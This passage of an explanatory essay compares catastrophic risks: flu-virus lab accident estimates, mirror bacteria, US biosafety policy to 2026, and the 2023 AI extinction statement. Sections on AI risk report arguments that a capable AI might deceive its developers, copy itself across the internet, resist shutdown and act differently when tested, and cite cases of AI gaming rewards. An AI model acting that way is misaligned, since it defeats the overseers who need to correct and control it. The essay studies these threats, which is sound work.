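| Yearly chance that a worker becomes infected | Below 1 in 70,000 | About 1 in 100, from a record of hours worked in one institute's laboratories |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Divides the risk by 10 | Some benefit, but 10 is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | Divides by about 3 | Existing rates already reflect vaccination against many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Divides by 5 | Works only if someone notices the exposure |
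| Less virus shed by a protected worker | Divides by 100 | Divides by 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | Divides by 100 | No data, and again someone must notice |
| Poorer spread among people than ordinary pandemic flu | Divides by 2 | Nobody can know this before doing an experiment |

For one full-time worker, the two sides' results differ by a factor of about two billion. The choice of records accounts for a factor of 700, the protections against infection for about 140, and the assumptions about spread for 20,000.

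As with gene splicing, the absence of viral infections in the records only puts a rough upper limit on the risk. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Viral infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories outside the United States.

A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they worked independently, when several of them depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose that 1% of infections go unnoticed until the worker has gone home and met other people, and that vaccination does not reduce spread in these cases. Even if the virus spreads only half as well as pandemic flu, the chance that an infection spreads is then at least 0.025%, a hundred times Fouchier's lowest figure of 0.00025%.

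In three incidents at the CDC that came to light in 2014, staff sent material out of high-containment laboratories, wrongly believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Sealed cabinets and staff vaccination at the laboratory that sends such material do not protect people at the laboratory that receives it.

Fouchier's argument about the death rate was stronger. The 60% figure comes from patients ill enough to see a doctor and be tested, so the true rate may be lower, though Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed that it was much lower. He could also cite ten years of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection.

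Fouchier's argument that the ferret viruses would probably spread poorly among people is more awkward for him, because if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful as a warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case where only a quarter of such viruses threaten people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high, and three out of four warnings to health officials would be false. Fouchier had argued in his original letter that ferrets can teach scientists how airborne spread works in general, as mice do for immunology. That is a fair defence of the research as basic science, but it gives up much of the claim about early warning.

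Fouchier's laboratory may well have been ten or a hundred times safer than average. But a chain of untested assumptions can't support a figure of 33 billion years, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain is much larger than the risk he calculated. Someone who thinks the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has only a 1% chance of being right should still put the risk at one in a million or more per laboratory-year, over 30,000 times Fouchier's upper figure.

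Fouchier also argued that nature was by far the greater threat, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That is a yearly chance of around 3%. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 14 laboratories would add a yearly chance of between 0.14% and 1.4%. At the upper end, a natural pandemic would be only a little more than twice as likely as a laboratory-made one.

### From a pandemic to extinction

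Even a pandemic that killed a billion people would leave most of humanity alive, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to add a step when they used research on dangerous viruses to estimate extinction risk.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity", a 2017 paper, starts from a 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the work happens in other countries, which gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. It then assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure it calls "somewhat arbitrary".

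They also tried two other methods. One used an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford. The other extended the pattern of past terrorist attacks and wars to events that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
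| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Pattern of past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. In the survey row, the median answer was 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie supposed that the world spent $250 billion over a century on bringing health systems up to a minimum standard, and that this cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth. For this calculation they rounded the years of life at stake down to 10 million billion. If the risk is 2%, the spending saves 2 trillion years of life on average, at 12.5 cents each. Counting 50 years to a life, the cost per life saved runs from about $6 to $80,000 across their range of risk estimates.

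Nearly all of this value lies in the distant future. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave later years less weight, using a discount rate of 5% a year, the method based on research accidents gave a cost of $330,000 to $16 million per year of life. Rich countries usually regard anything under about $100,000 as good value in healthcare. The survey method still gave a cost below that, at $1,300 to $52,000, but its respondents were guessing. A government that cares mainly about people now alive should therefore put ordinary healthcare first unless it trusts the survey.

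The ranking within biosecurity is more robust. Under every method, preventing extinction was better value for money than preventing small attacks, because small attacks kill so few people.

### American policy from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate, the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. Officials identified 18 NIH projects that the pause might affect. Surveillance and vaccine development continued.

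According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review system. Officials would decide whether to fund proposed experiments that might produce an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) thought the process was too secretive and wanted the government to publish its reviews before the work began.

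Covid-19 made the subject far more political, whatever the virus's origin. The government drew up a broader review policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write new rules. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects were halted. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

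The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, bars federal agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. These results include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, and re-creating an extinct one. An independent board must review any project that might come close to the prohibited work. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

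The ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under this ban, but it is much less clear what else would. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of particular pathogens, whereas this one applies to any microbe and relies on scientists to judge the consequences in advance. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, said the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

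The 2025 suspension stays in force until the funding agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (November 2026) and 180 days (January 2027).

The main gap is privately funded research, because the ban covers only work the government pays for. Institutions that take federal money for biology must report such work even when it is privately funded, but extending the ban to it would take new legislation. A new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). In August 2026, the NIH also proposed replacing its guidelines on gene splicing, which date from the years after Asilomar, with rules for all biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

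### Withholding a paper and withholding a model

AI developers face a similar choice about whether to release a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released the full version's weights that November, having seen no strong evidence of harm. The flu papers had also come out in full within a year of the first alarm.

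Withholding a model's weights probably prevents more misuse than withholding a paper does. A reader of Fouchier's paper would still have needed a laboratory, materials and much tacit knowledge to repeat his work. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, including whatever skill its developers built into it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

A company can also let people use a model while keeping the weights on its own computers. It can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The advisory board had no comparable option in 2011, because nobody could supervise what happened to the missing details of a flu paper once a health official had them. Keeping those details secret would therefore have sacrificed more of the benefit than keeping a model's weights secret does. Outside researchers lose something when they can't examine the weights, but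 most users lose very little.

The motives for secrecy also differ. Scientists earn their reputations by publishing, so a virologist who keeps a result secret gives up professional recognition. An AI company that keeps its weights secret may just be protecting its product from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was also a reason.

In both virology and AI, secrecy works least well against people who can work out the details themselves. Once other virologists heard that a bird flu virus could spread between ferrets, they knew the experiment was worth trying, even without the details. An AI company similarly encourages its rivals when it announces that its model has a new ability.

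Secrecy also doesn't prevent accidents. By the time the board read the flu papers, the viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, and cutting a few paragraphs would not have made an escape less likely. Similarly, keeping a model's weights private cannot prevent a loss of control inside the company that trained it. This is a good reason to make decisions about risk before an experiment begins, which American policy on viruses is now meant to ensure. The equivalent for AI would be to make those decisions before training.

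The government has not gone that far even for AI in biology. The July 2026 policy applies when a scientist proposes to make an organism that a computer has helped to design, but it generally does not cover the design work or the software. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead set up a group to monitor developments.

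## Mirror bacteria: a warning about an organism not yet made

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria themselves, tried to stop anyone from making them. They thought nobody could do so for at least another ten years, whereas the bird flu viruses already existed when officials began to argue about them.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but however you turn one, it will not match the other. Chemists call this chirality. Living things nearly always use only one form. They build DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones, and nobody knows why.

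Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together, and those of opposite handedness often fit poorly, like a left glove on a right hand. The body therefore breaks down a mirror-image drug slowly, so a dose lasts longer, and the immune system tends to react to it more mildly. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is one of many scientists who make mirror molecules. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) reports that dozens are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases.

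A mirror bacterium would be a reproducing cell in which all of these molecules were reversed. None exists, though scientists might eventually build one. Evolution could not produce one because it changes organisms in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

### How the builders changed their minds

A few chemists saw the danger early. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that after a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, others pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Biologists did not take the idea seriously because it seemed too remote.

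In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation, an American government funder. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, recalls, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." No specialist in immunology or infectious disease attended. That year the foundation awarded three million dollars for work on synthetic mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German government funders also supported mirror biology.

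Kevin Esvelt, who would later forecast that tens of thousands of people could learn how to start a pandemic, began looking into mirror life at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded his work. In February 2022 he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised them with ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. A larger group then tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass came to think that much of his work over 20 years might be helping to prepare the way for a catastrophe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the foundation's first grant, was embarrassed that she had missed the problem.

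*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and Thomas Inglesby, who had helped to estimate the risk from bird flu laboratories. They thought nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary, and they asked funders not to support any attempt.

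The change of mind by Adamala, Glass and others deserves some weight, because scientists who give up their own projects have little to gain from exaggerating the danger. The number of signatories is weaker evidence, because experts who remained unconvinced would not have signed.

The signatories also had to decide whether to make their warning public. Matthew Meselson's advice on biological weapons was to keep quiet. But the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists with public grants, who would have carried on without a warning. Publication was also less risky than it would have been for a weapon that a small group could make right away. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories say the capability is 10 to 30 years away and would take incredible resources and expertise.

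### The reason for concern

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues feared that the immune systems of people and many animals and plants would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

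Some of the usual reasons for doubting that disease could kill everyone would not apply to mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that lived in soil and water would not need human carriers to reach remote places. People could keep catching it from their surroundings, and medicines would do nothing for the crops and wild species it also infected.

At Asilomar in 1975, biologists settled a similar worry by agreeing to work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution for mirror bacteria, arguing that such safeguards could fail through evolution or human error and that other people could repeat the work without them.

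### Doubts about survival and about timing

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. He later told Ornes that as a threat to humanity it was "about position 382 on my list". Glass replied that many of the signatories had also expected mirror bacteria to starve outside the laboratory, until their analysis suggested that the bacteria could find enough to live on.

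Scientists disagree about immunity too. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He signed the warning after concluding that the body would have trouble at an earlier step, detecting the infection. Critics answer that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs come in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than the single mirror molecules scientists have tested.

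That is a good objection, because the signatories' case is weakest where it moves from single molecules to a whole organism. Experiments on harmless mirror molecules could supply some of the missing evidence, and both sides want more of them. But the only conclusive test would be to make the bacterium, and if reassurances about its safety were wrong, we would find out too late. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one.

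Zhu's main objection is that the danger is too distant to justify restrictions. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts, and his own group needed nearly four years to make a large piece of one mirror protein. The signatories largely agree about the difficulty but do not accept it as a reason to forgo restrictions.

Zhu would treat the first ordinary cell built from its parts as a checkpoint. He argues that a mirror version would be so much harder to build that governments would still have time to act, and would know more by then. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, reply that international agreements are slow and that technology has often arrived sooner than people expected. They suggest that $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, could produce a mirror bacterium in less than ten years.

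Waiting may also make a ban harder to pass. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he can imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking the public to trust it. No such company exists today to lobby against a ban. Restraint over gene splicing weakened once there was money to be made, and that is the best argument for acting before anyone has a large financial stake in mirror life.

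### What a ban would cost

Ellington compared the warning to "banning the transistor" for fear of cybercrime decades later. Sven Klussmann, who founded a pharmaceutical company, also thinks "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

Adamala and colleagues answer that they want no new limits on most mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Mirror bacteria would have few uses. They might make mirror-image drugs, but chemists can already make those drugs in other ways. The analogy with the transistor is therefore poor, because banning mirror bacteria alone would sacrifice very little compared with the computers that a ban on transistors would have prevented.

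The objection is stronger against restrictions on earlier steps. Adamala and colleagues also wanted to prevent production of certain components, but scientists disagree about which ones. They disagree most sharply about a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop short of making one. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up the search for new drugs. Zhu has a professional stake in the answer, as would anyone else with the expertise to judge it. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he suggested at a workshop in 2025 that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

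Two of the signatories, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also wanted more than a prohibition and joined three colleagues in calling for a more nuanced public debate about the earlier technologies (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025, *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*).

### Meetings, reviews and a footnote

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

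The American National Academies held a two-day workshop that September. The published record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists individual opinions and no agreed conclusion. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to choose measures against it. A third, James Smith, who had signed the 2024 warning, asked for clear milestones at which research would pause for a review of the risks.

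The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the danger, had requested the workshop. Eleven of the signatories advise the fund, and its funders include Coefficient Giving, which paid for Esvelt's early research. The German review had no such reported connection, so it is better evidence than another meeting of the same network would be.

International bodies have mostly sided with the signatories. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits and called catastrophic harm plausible. In March 2026 the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". They proposed a global forum to agree on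 red lines, according to a summary of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*. The argument has persuaded official advisers, but their statements add little new evidence because they rely heavily on the 2024 analysis.

Binding rules are scarcer. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. A footnote in the U.S. government's July 2026 policy on high-risk biology lists mirror organisms as an example of work that federal money cannot support, but this does not stop privately funded laboratories. By September no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to 虎嗅网.

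In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 global threats to health. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission left out mirror life because nobody has made it and it is too early to quantify the danger. This was sensible for a study that measures each threat in years of healthy life. But the omission does not mean the risk is small, and any ranking that requires numbers will tend to miss dangers of this kind.

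### The comparison with superintelligent AI

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, does not yet exist either. Neither it nor mirror bacteria have caused any disasters to study, so warnings about both rest on how they would be expected to work. Biologists argue that immune systems recognize molecules by their shape and would miss mirror-image ones. AI researchers argue that a very capable system with the wrong aims would have reasons to resist correction and might succeed.

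The mechanism of harm is better understood for mirror bacteria than for AI, because chemists can show exactly why one molecule fails to fit another. But AI researchers can study weaker versions of what they fear by watching existing systems for deception or attempts to escape, while biologists have no weaker form of a mirror bacterium to examine. Evidence about AI should therefore build up gradually, although a system clever enough to defeat its overseers may behave differently from those already tested.

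The largest difference is commercial demand. Mirror bacteria have no market, while AI companies are competing to build more capable systems and customers already depend on them. This affects the case for a ban. Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology would save 100,000 lives but might also kill a billion people. Banning it would save lives on average if the chance of disaster were above 0.01%. If the technology would save 100 million lives instead, the chance would have to be above 10%. Someone could therefore think superintelligence a hundred times more likely than mirror life to end in disaster and still find a ban on mirror life easier to justify.

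A ban on mirror life would also be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, because a cell either reproduces with reversed molecules or it doesn't. Superintelligence has no agreed test, and developers may approach it through a series of useful products, each only somewhat better than the last. The dispute about ribosomes shows that limits become hard to define in biology too when regulators try to stop work well short of the final step. But they can at least argue about a short list of components, most of which few laboratories are trying to make.

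The few people who had set out to build mirror bacteria also agreed to stop, and the signatories know of nobody who still has that goal. They could move to other research without giving up their careers. Leading AI developers, by contrast, have asked for ways to slow down together but continue to build. The biologists' agreement covers only the organism, and Zhu has not given up his work on a mirror ribosome.

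Zhu argues that if a possibility as distant as mirror life justified a moratorium on basic research, many other dangers, including some in computer science, would warrant precautionary rules too. He means this as a reason to reject the moratorium, but someone who worries about AI could accept the additional rules. The case against mirror bacteria also rests on the possibility that the harm would be irreversible and on the small benefits of making them. The harm from superintelligence may well be irreversible too, and superintelligence looks much closer than mirror life, but hardly anyone thinks its benefits would be small.

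## The 2023 extinction statement and the case for ranking AI above biology

About eighteen months before biologists warned against mirror bacteria, many of the people building advanced AI signed a 22-word warning about their own field. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

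David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. The shorter format worked, but it also let people sign while meaning quite different things.

### Who signed

Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the dangers, while the executives continued to build the technology they were warning about.

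Several people who had long worried about biological threats also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They include Martin Rees, who wrote in 2001 that biological advances terrified him most; Kevin Esvelt, who helped start the campaign against mirror life; and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 estimates of extinction risk from engineered disease. Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, signed as well.

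The signatures of some leading specialists in biological risk show that they took extinction from AI seriously, but not that they thought AI was the greater danger, because the statement doesn't rank the risks. It also refers specifically to extinction from AI but to pandemics in general, and no pandemic has come close to killing everyone. Someone could sign it and still think an engineered pathogen was more likely than AI to end humanity.

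The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself, describing the risk in its heading as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The coverage surprised at least one signatory, the computer security expert Schneier. He wrote two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had thought he was agreeing to put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Fewer people therefore feared extinction than signed, though the gap is probably small among AI researchers who, like Hinton, have expressed that fear elsewhere.

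### Who did not sign

No leader of Meta signed the statement, although two of the company's employees did. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. Two weeks after the statement, he called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected this to take many years and trusted experts to keep AI safe. He thought the fear that AI would take over the world was a projection of human nature onto machines.

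Most people who fear loss of control over AI argue that power is useful for almost any aim, so a system might seek it as a means. They do not assume that machines will share the human appetite for power, and LeCun is right that machines need not.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had not signed either (The Decoder, *Existential risk*). He had spent months warning against the hasty adoption of AI, yet he told a reporter that the existential threat might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, admitted in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and said he would talk to people who could explain it. He also reported a colleague's view that a large, quiet majority in the field did not share the fear.

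A survey from the same year partly supports this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 40% of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The question did not cover extinction, and power-seeking AI could emerge without anyone dying.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the most careful objection on the day of the statement. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. Covid-19 was still spreading, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, while runaway AI seemed to depend on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They also distrusted the executives, who had asked for regulations that might entrench their companies. In their view, if the executives really believed that current systems or their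 immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

This last challenge is awkward for the companies, but an executive may sincerely believe that a danger is real and that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. Outsiders can't easily distinguish that belief from an excuse. The executives' motives also don't determine whether they are right, and Hinton, who gave up his job, had less to gain from exaggeration than they did.

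### Why AI might be the graver danger

A microbe cannot plan for a quarantine or notice that scientists are working on a vaccine. Evolution does help microbes get around defences, as the later variants of Covid-19 showed, but it works by trial and error and selects for spread more than for killing. Epidemics also tend to leave survivors. A skilled designer might remove some of a microbe's natural limits before release, but the microbe could not devise a new approach once people had countered the first.

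Rendall and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could resist being switched off. Training rewards a system for what it does but reveals little about why it does it, so a system may behave well in training and pursue some other aim afterwards. Whatever that aim is, more resources will usually help the system achieve it, and being switched off will usually prevent it from doing so. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to deceive its developers, copy itself across the internet, or persuade people to leave it running.

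Such a system could do great harm without hostility. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's remark about a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way.

The damage from AI might also be permanent. Epidemics end and the survivors can rebuild, but people might never regain control from a system far more capable than they are. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to small children trying to control an adult, and conclude that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

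Supporters of this view can add that a superintelligent system could presumably design a pathogen and would have other means of doing harm, so it could be at least as destructive as any engineered disease. This is true almost by definition, but we can't infer from it how likely anyone is to build such a system or whether its aims would conflict with ours.

### Why biology might still come first

Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and scientists understand how. For an AI system to take permanent control, someone would have to build a superintelligent system, its aims would have to conflict with human ones, it would have to defeat the people overseeing it, and they would have to fail to recover.

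Disagreements about each step multiply. Suppose one researcher gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and another gives each step 20%. The first arrives at an overall probability of about 41%, and the second at 0.16%. A fourfold difference at each step becomes a 256-fold difference in the result. This partly explains why intelligent people can study the same arguments and differ so much in how alarmed they are.

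Splitting a danger into a long chain of steps can also make it look smaller than it is. Ron Fouchier's estimate of one escape in 33 billion years went wrong partly because he treated his safeguards as independent. The steps towards losing control of AI are not independent either. A system that can deceive its developers is more likely to escape their control, and people who estimate each step separately may overlook this.

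*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI depends on people to run mines, power stations, chip factories and data centres. A superintelligent system would therefore presumably want to keep people alive, at least until machines could do all of that work. The paper argues that full automation is a long way off, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and that people could see the danger growing at each stage and step in.

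This is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against loss of control, because a system could need people and still rule them, as a dictator needs farmers. The checkpoints would help only if people noticed the danger and were willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A company that has spent billions of dollars reaching a checkpoint also has a strong incentive to continue past it.

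James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that anyone can say anything constructive about a form of intelligence we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were dangerous before modern medicine, even though they were hard to conceive of then. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds ignorance reassuring, but ignorance isn't evidence of danger either, since many other inconceivable threats have presumably never existed.

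The history of pandemics is weaker evidence for ranking biology first than it seems. Past pandemics make it easy to believe that an engineered one could kill millions, but they don't show that any disease could kill everyone.

The evidence favours ranking engineered pathogens above AI as the danger more likely to kill millions of people in a way we already understand. Neither has a precedent for causing extinction or a permanent loss of control, but AI's ability to plan around defences seems a good reason to rank it first for those outcomes. That second ranking assumes that superintelligent AI is coming, which the critics of 2023 thought was a distant prospect.

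### How the positions have moved

The argument that AI is too distant to worry about has held up worst. LeCun expected machines to outsmart people only after many years, and Lazar and his colleagues thought runaway AI would need a breakthrough nobody could anticipate. According to Rendall and colleagues, by October 2026 AI agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering, and many people expected AI to match the best humans at most mental work within a decade. A few thought it already had. Rendall and colleagues also cite recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward, a weak version of the behaviour the 2023 signatories feared.

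Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, found no consensus among experts on whether or how AI could cause extinction. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that none of their scenarios is inevitable.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is the clearest sign that the two camps of 2023 have drawn closer. Its contributors, many of them from Chinese companies and universities, were most concerned about criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems. They thought that catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that the conditions that might trigger them were poorly understood. This view is much like that of Lazar and his colleagues. Yet two of the three people who led the work, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed the extinction statement. They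 evidently see no contradiction in dealing with present harms first and preparing for worse ones, for example by testing systems for dangerous abilities before release.

### A biological catastrophe with AI's help

Lazar and his colleagues also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and do it much earlier. Their argument has held up well, and it suggests a third position, that the most likely AI catastrophe is a biological one.

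Steven Pinker expected to win his bet with Rees partly because few people both want to commit mass murder and know how. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, widespread access to AI could give more of the people with the motive the skill they lack.

The third position avoids most of the contested assumptions, since it requires neither a superintelligent system nor a machine with aims of its own. It does require AI to supply enough practical skill to make a difference, which sceptics about bioweapons would doubt because so much of that skill is tacit. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps, so this dispute depends less on speculation than the one about loss of control.

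The economist and blogger Noah Smith has come close to this position. In his Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he sets rogue AI aside because he expects a system capable of controlling the physical world to understand that peaceful coexistence serves it better than genocide. He observes that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That is a shaky basis for confidence, since people keep the peace partly because they need one another and can retaliate, and human intelligence has done little to protect the species that stood in our way.

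Smith's warnings about viruses made with AI have also drawn criticism. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes a rebuttal by Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and evaluates AI systems for protein design. Wilke's experience makes him a better judge than Smith of what such systems can do now, but gives him less of an advantage in predicting what they will do in ten years.

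If the third position is right, it matters less which danger ranks first. Vaccines, outbreak detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would protect people both from an attacker with an AI assistant and from an AI system that tried to use a pathogen itself. They would not protect people from a system that gained control through hacking, money or persuasion. The third position therefore seems a better guide to the next few years than to the rest of the century.

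### Five points of comparison with nuclear weapons

The signatories named nuclear war as well as pandemics. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort. How far this precedent applies to AI depends on what made nuclear weapons controllable.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
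|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None as hard to get | Advanced chips, at least for now |
| Visibility to inspectors | High, because production needs large plants | Low, because the same equipment makes vaccines | Large data centres are visible, but a system's abilities are not |
| Capable actors | Nine states | Many states; experts dispute how many small groups | A few developers can train the best systems; far more people can use them |
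| Speed of spread | Missiles arrive within about half an hour, but explosions do not multiply | Weeks to months around the world | Possibly hours, for a copy sent over the internet |
| Can defence keep up? | No reliable shield; states rely on deterrence | Often, but after a delay | Unknown for a system that adapts |

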